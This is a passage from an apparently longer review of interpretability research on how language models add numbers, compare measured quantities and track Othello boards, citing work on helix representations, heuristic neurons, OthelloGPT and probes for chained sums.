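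Lindsey and colleagues emphasise the reuse, which they call a "generalizable abstraction". Column addition also relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums. Haiku combines entries from its tables in contexts as different as code and citations, and can pass the result from one table to a later step. Its circuit therefore has steps that depend on earlier ones, as a procedure does. It is less clear whether the circuit would work on unfamiliar numbers, because the evidence covers unfamiliar settings but hardly any longer numbers.

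The method may make the computation look shallower than it is. A transcoder feature can write to every later layer, and once it is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty for activity. Training can therefore favour one early feature with distant effects over a chain of features that follows the model's real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced a chain of dependent steps with a sum of single-step circuits. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison on the 18-layer model, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with features that write to only one layer. Some of the difference comes from merging steps that repeat the same information, but path length is still a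 poor measure of serial depth.

Haiku's method avoids the carry, but on numbers this short it needs about as many serial steps as column addition, even if the graph for 36 + 59 is taken at face value. Column addition can look up 6 + 9 and 3 + 5 at the same time and then add the carry to the tens. Haiku looks up a rough size and a last digit at the same time and then combines them. A preference for quick computation would therefore not explain why training produced Haiku's method instead of column addition.

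## Evidence that the same models add by rotating points on circles

Haiku finds 95 by combining the sum's approximate size with its last digit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a geometric account of how smaller models might do something similar. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, in which Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristics, and Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B. On their account, these models store each number as positions on circles and add two numbers by adding their angles. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues had described this method, now known as the Clock algorithm, in tiny networks trained on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock.

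Kantamneni and Tegmark tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent. Pythia got only 30 per cent of additions right in tests by Nikankin and colleagues, but those tests used numbers up to 300 and no instructions. Kantamneni and Tegmark put a short instruction before each sum.

### A line and four circles

On a circle of period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a ÷ T, so numbers that differ by T share a point. The period-2 circle separates odd from even numbers, and the period-10 circle separates last digits. The period-100 circle gives a number's place within its hundred. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the residual stream at a number's token as

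helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The bracket holds nine values: the number itself, which gives a straight line, and a pair of coordinates for each of the four circles. C is a table of fitted weights that turns these values into a vector as long as the model's internal vectors. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, the shape of a spring, and the researchers also call the four-circle version a helix.

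To add 36 and 59, the model would add their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 within its hundred |

No carry passes from units to tens, because the period-100 circle already includes the units. The four rotations can also run in parallel.

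The line alone is too imprecise for reliable addition in GPT-J, although in principle a model could use it to add two numbers as lengths. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99. The line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100. The typical error on each number was still about 1.6, while a sum has to be right to within a half. The circles of short period can correct such errors because neighbouring numbers lie far apart on them.

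### Testing the circles by patching

Kantamneni and Tegmark first noticed the circles in a Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different periods. GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 359 had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. This evidence is fragile because the wave of period 2 disappeared from the analysis when they included one more number.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show more generally, in *Convergent Evolution*, that a strong wave doesn't mean a network has arranged the numbers in a usable way. They found waves with the same periods in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a count of how often each number appears in text. They then trained several kinds of network on the same text and used a linear probe to read each number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect classification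 scores 100, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, scored about 0, although its wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

The patching experiments are better evidence. Suppose GPT-J runs on 20 + 59, and the researchers replace its vector for 20 with the formula's approximation of its vector for 36. If the formula captures what the model uses, the logit of 95 should rise. They compared the rise with the effect of the real vector and with a strong baseline, the nine directions that capture most of the variation among the vectors (the first nine principal components). The figures are the largest average rise in the right answer's logit at any layer:

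| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the circles without the line scored 6.83, while a polynomial with as many terms scored 3.09. The helix also worked when the researchers fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and tested it on the rest, but it failed when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector. Together, these results make it very likely that GPT-J relies on the circles when it adds. On three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the baseline, so the vectors must hold something else that those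 tasks use.

### Four stages in GPT-J

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0, and Kantamneni and Tegmark divide its work on a sum into four stages:

1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read the sum's helix and raise the logit of the answer.

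Twenty of the 448 heads account for 83.9 per cent of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of them carry the original numbers, five late ones write the sum to the output, and four do some of both. Two measurements support dividing the MLPs at layer 19. Up to layer 18, the sum's helix fits each successive MLP's output better, and most of the effect passes through later components. From layer 19 on, the fit worsens and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports a similar division of labour in GPT-NeoX-20B, where attention brings in the operands and the MLPs produce the result late.

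Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at single neurons. GPT-J still completed 80 per cent of the prompts when they kept 4,587 neurons, about 1 per cent, and set the others to their averages. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of straight lines and waves in the first number, the second number and their total. When they replaced the real inputs with these approximations, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance.

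That is a good result for thousands of neurons at once, but the formula has 27 adjustable values per neuron and includes waves that depend on the total. It would therefore also closely fit a neuron that reads a finished answer from the residual stream, however the model had computed that answer.

### Reading out 95

To see how the last stage could select an answer, score each candidate c by its distance from 95 on every circle:

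score(c) = cos(2π(95 − c)/2) + cos(2π(95 − c)/5) + cos(2π(95 − c)/10) + cos(2π(95 − c)/100)

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 93 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

The equal weights are a simplification, but the ranking implies that a noisy model should miss by ten far more often than by one, because the right answer scores well above 94 but outscores 85 only on the period-100 circle.

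GPT-J's wrong answers were ten too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and ten too high in 27.9 per cent. A forgotten carry would also make an answer ten too low, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether such errors were more common when the units digits added up to ten or more. They found no significant difference. A simpler explanation for the excess of low answers is that GPT-J's logits tend to fall as the candidate number rises, which favours 85 over 105 when the correct answer is 95.

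The table omits 195, which also scores 4 because 100 is a multiple of all four periods. The model needs the line or a longer period to exclude it. GPT-J seems to have a longer period, since many of its important neurons raise and lower logits in waves of period 200.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already produced both kinds of error on purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7 per cent right, then filtered waves out of its components' outputs. Removing the slow waves, those with periods longer than about ten, from the MLPs cut accuracy to 36 per cent. Wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Removing the fast waves from attention cut accuracy to 78 per cent, with errors smaller than 6. Filtering both the MLPs and attention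 cut accuracy further, to 6 per cent without the slow waves and 27 per cent without the fast ones. The slow waves supply a rough size and the fast ones supply remainders, much like the two paths in Haiku.

Zhou and colleagues found that the MLPs in their model mainly handled the size and attention mainly handled the remainders, whereas in GPT-J the MLPs do nearly all of the calculation. Two models can therefore use the same waves with different components.

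They also found that the circles come from training on ordinary text. A small GPT-2 trained only on addition reached 54 per cent accuracy. With number vectors taken from a model trained on text and kept fixed during training, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

### The missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find out how GPT-J gets from two helices to the helix of their sum. They suspect that it uses identities such as

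cos(x + y) = cos(x) × cos(y) − sin(x) × sin(y)

but they could not isolate this calculation in the model. It is the most important step, and without it the evidence for rotation is incomplete. If GPT-J represents every number as a helix, then the helix of 95 should appear at the last position however the model calculates 95. A large table with an entry for 36 + 59 could write the same vector.

Research on small networks shows how much this gap could hide. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer networks to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Some used the Clock, while others placed numbers on the same kind of circle and used a method that the researchers named the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points and works out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in. It needs an operation like taking an absolute value,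 which an MLP can do easily, where the Clock needs multiplication. The scores differ too:

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

Here k sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on a given circle. The extra factor is close to zero, whatever the sum, when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. The networks made up for this by using several circles. A Pizza network reached 32.8 per cent accuracy with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

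The distinction between Clock and Pizza networks depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, a number's remainders after division by several numbers with no common factor determine it within a certain range. For example, an odd number that is a multiple of 5 must end in 5.

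A model can represent items on a circle without using that circle to calculate. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Although Llama represents the months on a circle of twelve, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 rather than rotating August by six places. It does this addition with the same components it uses for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of this intermediate state into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14.

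It sometimes answered 114 instead, the kind of confusion to expect from circles whose periods all divide 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence was also weakest for Llama. The sum's helix described the last position less well in Llama than in the other two models, and some neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had found in Llama 3 looked unlike any in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama probably uses a modified method, and that even in GPT-J the Clock could be one of several methods working together. They suggest that Llama's different type of MLP may explain the difference. Each neuron in it multiplies two readings of the residual stream, the operation that the trigonometric identity requires.

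### A heuristic as one neuron's view of a circle

Llama's neurons offer the best chance to compare the two accounts directly. If a neuron reads the period-10 circle in the direction of 5, its input for a sum s is proportional to cos(2π(s − 5)/10), which is 1 if s ends in 5, 0.81 if s ends in 4 or 6, and lower for all other digits. If the neuron fires only when this cosine is above 0.9, a plot of its activity will show the rule "the result ends in 5". A neuron with the same threshold that reads the period-100 circle in the direction of 95 fires for sums from 88 to 102, and a researcher would label it as a range rule. So two types of heuristic found in Llama 3, remainders and ranges, could both come from neurons that each read a circle in one direction.

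Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fit this description. The 28 neurons in layer 18 mentioned earlier form groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. In the period-2 group, one neuron fires when the model adds an even and an odd number, and another fires when it adds two even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues would presumably have labelled both as parity heuristics. Removing just these two neurons shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

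The groups are more coordinated than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. Each neuron adds an arrow on its group's circle, with a length that depends on how strongly the neuron fires. Together the arrows point to the answer, though no single arrow has to. Setting all 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer instead left it at 86 per cent.

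On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one of their two readings for the starting point and the other for the amount to add, then multiplied the two. This is close to the step missing from the GPT-J account. On plain sums, however, every neuron's two readings mixed both numbers, so the separation is less clear where it would be most useful. Steering the model to a different sum also required making the signal on the circles ten times as strong, which suggests that Llama uses other information as well.

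Circles don't account for all of the heuristics. A neuron that took input only from the period-100 circle could not respond to results from 150 to 180 without also responding to 50 to 80 and 250 to 280, so the Llama 3 neuron for that range must also use the line or longer periods. Circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 also don't obviously explain the neuron for products that are multiples of 13, or neurons that respond to a few unrelated results. But Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for the Clock only in addition, and some of these neurons are used for other operations.

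### Columns of digits and the role of tokens

Baeumel and colleagues gave a third description of the same neurons in Llama 3 8B, as digit circuits, which are groups of neurons that each respond to one column of digits. They found similar groups in OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3 70B. Changing only the units group gave the predicted answer in 51 per cent of additions in Llama 3 8B, 44 per cent in OLMo 2 7B and 24 per cent in Llama 3 70B.

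Column and circle representations are nearly equivalent for the units digit, because the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 together specify it. They differ for the tens digit, because a column circuit represents it separately, while the period-100 circle represents the tens and units together.

The carry experiment could in principle distinguish circles from separate columns. It changed the units of 578 to those of a sum ending in 2. If only the three fast circles change, the period-100 circle still points to 78. The nearest number ending in 2 is then 82, so the model should favour 582 over 572, though only by a score of 3.97 to 3.93. Separate columns predict 572. Over 200 pairs of problems, Baeumel and colleagues found a much larger rise for answers like 572, without a carry. This fits separate columns, but in many such pairs the circles also favour the answer without a carry. If the original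 sum were 573, for example, 572 would be closer than 582. Sorting the pairs by which answer is nearer to the original sum would make this a fair test.

Baeumel and colleagues excluded carries when they identified the groups, which may have made the columns look more independent than they are in ordinary sums.

The description that fits also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens, since Llama 3 must produce all of 578 in one forward pass while Gemma 2 writes it digit by digit. Qwen3-4B also writes one digit at a time. Wen and colleagues found that its final-layer vectors cluster by the digit it is about to write and, within each cluster, by the carry. Vectors for columns with the same digit sum form a thread that runs through neighbouring clusters. For example, if the digits in a column add up to 1, the thread passes through the clusters for 1, 2 and 3 as the carry goes from 0 to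 2. The carry varies smoothly along the thread, so even this model represents it partly as a continuous quantity.

Fu and colleagues tested how tokenization affects the use of circles by training models only on addition. When numbers were split into several tokens, each part of the answer required a sum modulo 1,000, and the models learned circles. When each number was a single token, circles appeared with some training methods but not others. A model can therefore learn small sums without circles, and GPT-J's circles probably come more from how numbers appear in text than from what arithmetic requires.

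### Whether "algorithm" and "heuristics" exclude each other

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms, whereas Nikankin and colleagues put "without algorithms" in their title. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be the visible parts of a more organised method. The groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 support this for addition, since the same neuron can both follow a simple rule and contribute to a rotation.

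Some researchers go further and hold that any algorithm in a neural network consists of heuristics feeding into other heuristics. On this view, even planning or search would consist of many simple local rules, and a network generalises when it combines its rules in ways that did not occur in training. The view fits how networks are built, because a single neuron can do little more than detect a pattern and add a vector.

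The obvious objection is that such a theory is compatible with anything. A computer consists entirely of logic gates, each simpler than most heuristics, yet it still runs algorithms. Any computation can be broken into simple parts if the number of parts is unlimited. To make a prediction, the theory would need limits fixed in advance, such as how many other rules each rule may depend on or how many layers of rules a task may use.

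A more useful way to distinguish heuristics from an algorithm is by how the number of parts grows with the size of the problem. A table with a separate entry for each pair of numbers needs about a hundred times as many entries for every extra digit. With circles, each extra digit needs only one more, with period 1,000, then 10,000, and so on. The required precision stays about the same, because an error of 100 on the period-1,000 circle is the same angle as an error of 10 on the period-100 circle. If a model applied one rotation rule to every circle, there would be good reason to call it algorithmic, even if each of its neurons looked like a heuristic.

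No one has shown that GPT-J has such a rule. Its representations of numbers change abruptly at 100, which is partly why Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only two-digit numbers. Most sums of that size probably appeared in GPT-J's training text, so its correct answers don't show whether it uses a rotation that works for any two points or has learned a large set of pairs.

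## Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, and predicting Othello moves

Researchers have also proposed that models use bags of heuristics for two tasks outside the four arithmetic operations. A language model picks the larger of two measured quantities, and a small transformer predicts legal moves in the board game Othello.

### How close a comparison is

A model can't tell whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger from the numbers alone, because 110 is the larger number but 1.2 m is the greater length. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues studied such questions in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They measure how close a comparison is by its quantity margin:

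quantity margin = log(first number) − log(second number) + log(first unit) − log(second unit)

With base-10 logarithms and units measured in metres, the example gives

log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 = 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive, and the second is larger if it is negative. Here 1.2 m is larger than 110 cm by about 9 per cent.

The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on metric and imperial lengths and masses. Accuracy was high for large margins and fell as the margin approached zero. In one test it was 100 per cent when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75 to 79 per cent when the larger quantity was at most 58 per cent larger (a margin within 0.2 of zero). A model that converted both lengths to metres with small errors would make the same kind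 of mistakes, so this pattern doesn't show which method the models use.

### Common units or separate cues

A language model could compare 110 cm with 1.2 m by converting both to metres and comparing 1.10 with 1.20. It could instead add up two cues: a number cue that favours 110 cm because 110 is larger than 1.2, and a unit cue that favours 1.2 m because a metre is longer than a centimetre.

If the model represents all the values exactly, both methods give the right answer, because they add the same four terms of the margin in a different order. They can give different answers when the cues are coarse, for example if the model represents which number is larger but not by how much.

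Sasaki and colleagues compared the explanations with surrogate models, simple regressions that predict a language model's preference from a few chosen features. They defined the preference as the average log-probability per token of the answer "110 cm" minus that of "1.2 m". For metric lengths and the model Qwen3-4B-Base, the surrogates explained these shares of the variance in preference:

| Features in the surrogate | All comparisons | Margin within 0.2 of zero |
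|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger, which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units (in logs) | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Both quantities in a common unit (in logs) | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Quantity margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |

Near the boundary, two crude cues explain three quarters of the variance, while the true margin explains almost none of it. The coarseness of the cues makes the difference, since exact versions of the same two cues explain little more than the margin does (second row).

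The contrast between 2 and 76 per cent is partly due to the type of regression. If a model's preference jumps around a margin of zero, a straight line fitted to all comparisons will miss the jump, whereas a cue that records only a direction already includes one. With a small neural network as the surrogate, the margin explained 36 per cent of the variance near the boundary and the two exact differences explained 74 per cent. The gap is still large, but much smaller than in the table.

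The crude cues also can't explain how the model gets close comparisons right when the units differ. Any two of the metric units in the study differ by a factor of at least ten, so if two lengths are nearly equal, the one with the larger unit must have the smaller number. The cues are therefore identical for 110 cm against 1.2 m and for 130 cm against 1.2 m, and a model that used only these cues would give the same answer both times and be wrong once. But when the units are the same, the number cue is always right. The study includes such comparisons, which may account for part of the 76 per cent. Separate results for pairs with different units would show how much.

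In comparisons that mixed metric and imperial lengths, the crude cues did worse near the boundary than predicting the average preference. This is probably because some of these units are almost the same size. A yard is 0.91 metres, so knowing that a metre is longer barely helps to identify the longer quantity. Cues that also recorded roughly how large the differences were explained 30 per cent of the variation in preference.

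### Transplanting a difference

To test whether the differences affect the model's answers, the researchers used a form of activation patching called distributed alignment search. They used it to learn a rotation of the model's internal vectors meant to put the difference between the numbers in one block of 512 dimensions and the difference between the units in another.

Suppose the model is comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m. The researchers replace the first block with its values from "30 m or 2 m", where the number difference is log 15, or 1.18. They replace the second with its values from "4 mm or 7 cm", where the unit difference is −1. The sum is now 0.18 instead of −0.04, so the model should switch from 1.2 m to 110 cm. (The quantities are invented for illustration.)

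The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit. Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer in 89.1 per cent of cases, averaged over three middle layers, where chance was 50 per cent. Blocks trained to hold the two quantities on a common scale reached 80.8 per cent, and blocks for the four separate numbers and units reached 77.7 per cent. Random rotations and swapping the two transplants did no better than chance.

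These results are good evidence that the model compares number with number and unit with unit, but much weaker evidence that it does so crudely, because the researchers calculated the predicted answer by adding the exact differences. A model could pass the test by computing both differences precisely and adding them, which is a correct method that doesn't require converting to a common unit. The rival blocks also worked well above chance, so the model's vectors contain something like the converted quantities too.

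### A heuristic defined by the task

Sasaki and colleagues call a rule a heuristic if it is simple and gives the wrong answer for at least one possible pair of quantities. "Choose the larger number" fails when comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, and "choose the larger unit" fails when comparing 130 cm with 1.2 m. The sign of the quantity margin always gives the right answer, so it isn't a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues, by contrast, started from what individual neurons in Llama 3 respond to.

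A definition based on the task doesn't depend on which patterns researchers notice inside a model, so it avoids some of the doubts about the Llama 3 categories. But it classifies each rule separately, and rules that fail on their own can be exact when combined, as the two differences are. So finding heuristics in this sense doesn't show that the model's overall method is approximate.

The researchers accept this. They write that their methods don't rule out exact computation, and that it may coexist with heuristics in one model. When it reasons in writing, a related model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, often does convert units. For example, it rewrote 4.597 cm as 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm.

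### A board inside a network trained on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter several squares.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. One version, with eight layers and 25 million parameters, was trained on randomly generated legal games. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

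Researchers can use probes to recover the board from the network's activity. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, but probes that sorted discs into "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move, were over 99 per cent accurate from the end of the fourth layer. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), who review this work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the directions that their own probe used after layer 5. They then trained a new probe, and its accuracy fell to chance, so the network seems to hold only one linear copy of the board at that point. When researchers edit this copy, the predicted moves change to those that are legal on the edited board, which shows that the network uses it.

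This is causal evidence that the network represents the board internally, but it doesn't show how the network works out the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. A network could do either with one compact procedure or with thousands of special cases and end up with the same readable board.

Even when the board is readable from a network, the network may treat the same position inconsistently. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites research on an OthelloGPT trained on championship games, which could predict a move as legal after one sequence but not after another that led to the same board. Networks trained on random games did not have this problem.

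### Working out who owns a disc

The obvious way to track an Othello board is to update it after every move. This takes up to 60 updates in order, because the discs that a move flips depend on earlier flips. OthelloGPT processes every move but has only eight layers, and from move 29, a layer at move 30 can only use what lower layers computed. If layer 5 finishes the board for move 29, layer 6 is the first layer that can use it at move 30. A reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) made this argument in a comment and concluded that the network must work from partly computed boards.

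Lin and colleagues think that the Othello model aggregates many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. Their main example is neuron 421 in layer 1 (counting from zero), which marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The label is "theirs" because any discs that A4 traps on that line now belong to the player who just moved, the opponent of the player to move next.

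The rule is often right, but playing A4 may flip discs in another direction. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note that accompanies the post, tracks the neuron through 50 games. In six games, B4 or C4 was empty and the neuron correctly did not fire. In another seven, both squares were occupied but at least one should have stayed "mine", and the neuron fired anyway. The network still represented the correct owner by layer 4 at the latest.

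The note also traces part of the mechanism. Three attention heads in the first layer carry the information that B4 appeared earlier in the game. Without that information, another neuron fires and keeps neuron 421 from firing. The rule therefore has internal steps, but it applies only to this line. A compact procedure would presumably treat the same arrangement the same way anywhere on the board.

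One neuron is a small sample, and in the game the note examines most closely, the rule accounts for only 20 to 25 per cent of the change in the network's estimate of who owned C4. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tested the idea on a larger scale. Each rule specified a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end of the line. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rule applied and set the other MLP neurons to their averages. In most layers, the network then detected flips no better than it did with every MLP neuron set to its average. It did better only in later layers, where the test left many neurons in place.

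Maar considers this mild evidence against interpretable rules in single neurons, but tested only one family of rules and hasn't ruled out a bug in the code. Maar also found that attention heads roughly copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. An approximation of this mechanism matched the real attention output on the colour of 82 per cent of discs. The network may therefore reuse and correct earlier estimates of the board, which would make its computation more serial than a set of independent rules.

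### Finding the legal moves

The evidence for rules is stronger in the second half of the task. A move to a square is legal if at least one of that square's 15 to 18 patterns is present. For example, G1 is legal if it is empty, G2 is "theirs" and G3 is "mine". The whole board has 1,036 such patterns.

Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that detect a group of patterns for one square almost perfectly. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each serve a single square covered 75 per cent of all patterns. With a looser standard, and counting neurons that serve several squares, coverage rose to 91 per cent. Removing such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its square by an average of 1.5 per cent and hardly affected other squares. In the last layer, removal raised the probability instead, so the neurons there seem to suppress moves. The network has to give all legal moves about the same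 probability, and these neurons may correct for squares that several rules support.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting each neuron with a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Trees with at most four questions in a row fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The network remained accurate when the researchers replaced the well-fitted neurons with the outputs of their trees. This is stronger evidence than a label, because it shows that the rules can replace the neurons they describe.

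Singh and colleagues also removed the neurons for one pattern and measured the change in a square's logit. The logit fell by 1.61 in positions where that pattern made the square legal and by 0.72 in positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The network therefore uses partly separate neurons to predict the same move when different patterns make it legal, as a collection of local rules would. But the move often remained likely after the removal, and Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms contribute.

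A network trained on legal Othello moves may also learn only as much about the board as it needs to predict them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes networks that were trained on Othello moves and then trained further to output the whole board. Their boards often contained errors but still implied exactly the right set of legal moves. The paper also describes training networks on new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. It measured whether a network gave the same answer for games that reached the same board, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer with Othello training scored 0.70, and one without it scored 0.71.

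### When local rules are enough

Local rules suit legal Othello moves because the correct rule is itself a list of local patterns. If the internal board is right, a network with a detector for every pattern only has to check whether any of them fires. Each detector misses moves that are legal for other reasons, but it is never wrong when its pattern is present. In contrast, neither of the two cues for comparing quantities is reliable alone, and near the boundary they conflict whenever two metric units differ. The model has to weigh them precisely, to within 0.04 for 110 cm against 1.2 m.

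Another comment on the Othello post suggests that a list of local rules may still count as an algorithm if a short description can generate the whole list. A short description can generate the rules for legal moves, because all 1,036 patterns are the same arrangement in different places, directions and lengths. But the network doesn't seem to have learned them as one rule, since only some patterns have clean detectors.

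Limited depth can also explain more about OthelloGPT than about comparing quantities. OthelloGPT can't replay 60 moves in sequence in eight layers, so its use of approximate rules for the board may result more from the limits of its architecture than from a bias in training. Comparing quantities needs only two subtractions, which can run in parallel, and one addition. Finding which number is larger also takes a comparison, so crude cues save hardly any serial steps. As with Haiku's addition, a bias toward quick computation would not explain their use.

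## Chained sums without written steps

To see whether a model can carry out steps that depend on one another, a chained sum looks like a better test than a comparison of two lengths:

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. What is c?

Working in order gives the values 8, 5 and 9. Models rarely fail such problems when they can write out the steps, so researchers make them answer immediately.

Even so, a model can solve the problem without following the chain. Substituting each equation into the next gives c = 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, and the model can add these four numbers in two parallel rounds without computing that b is 5. Researchers therefore look inside the model for the intermediate values.

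### Where a step-by-step solver would keep the 5

A model processes text from left to right, so it can compute 8 at the end of the first equation and store it there. Attention in a higher layer can then copy the 8 to the end of the second equation, where the model computes 5. The intermediate values therefore move both up through the layers and rightwards through the text. A model could also copy all the numbers to the last token of the prompt and do the whole calculation there. A probe on that token would then find 8 in some layer, 5 in a higher one and 9 in a higher one still.

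Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, looked for this second pattern. One of the problems was E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, where the values from E to A are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. Yu recorded the activity at the last token for 2,000 problems, trained a classifier for each layer and variable on 1,600 of them, and tested it on the other 400. All values lay between 0 and 19, so a guess would be right 5 per cent of the time.

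Yu compared two models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is a general model with 80 layers, which Yu simply told to answer directly. The other was a version of Mistral 7B that other researchers had trained on word problems while gradually removing the written steps, much as Bai and colleagues did for multiplication. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Variables | Original | Equations in reverse order | All values divided by 10 |
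|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen | 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen | 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |
| Mistral | 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral | 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

In Qwen, the probes found the starting value and the answer in late layers, but hardly any trace of the values in between, especially in longer problems. In Mistral, the values appeared in order. The second value became readable around layer 20 with three variables and around layer 23 with four. With five, Mistral ran out of layers before it reached the last two values, and its accuracy was no better than guessing.

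So the model that showed signs of working through the steps internally was much worse at the task. Qwen is ten times larger, which may explain its higher accuracy but not why its intermediate values were so hard to find. Yu suggests that Qwen guesses from experience. It can't have memorised many whole problems, since five variables with 20 possible values each allow 3.2 million combinations. It may instead have added the signed numbers directly. In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that the most advanced models of the time could add as many as 15 two-digit numbers without written steps, although they hypothesise that the models keep track of discrete internal states while adding.

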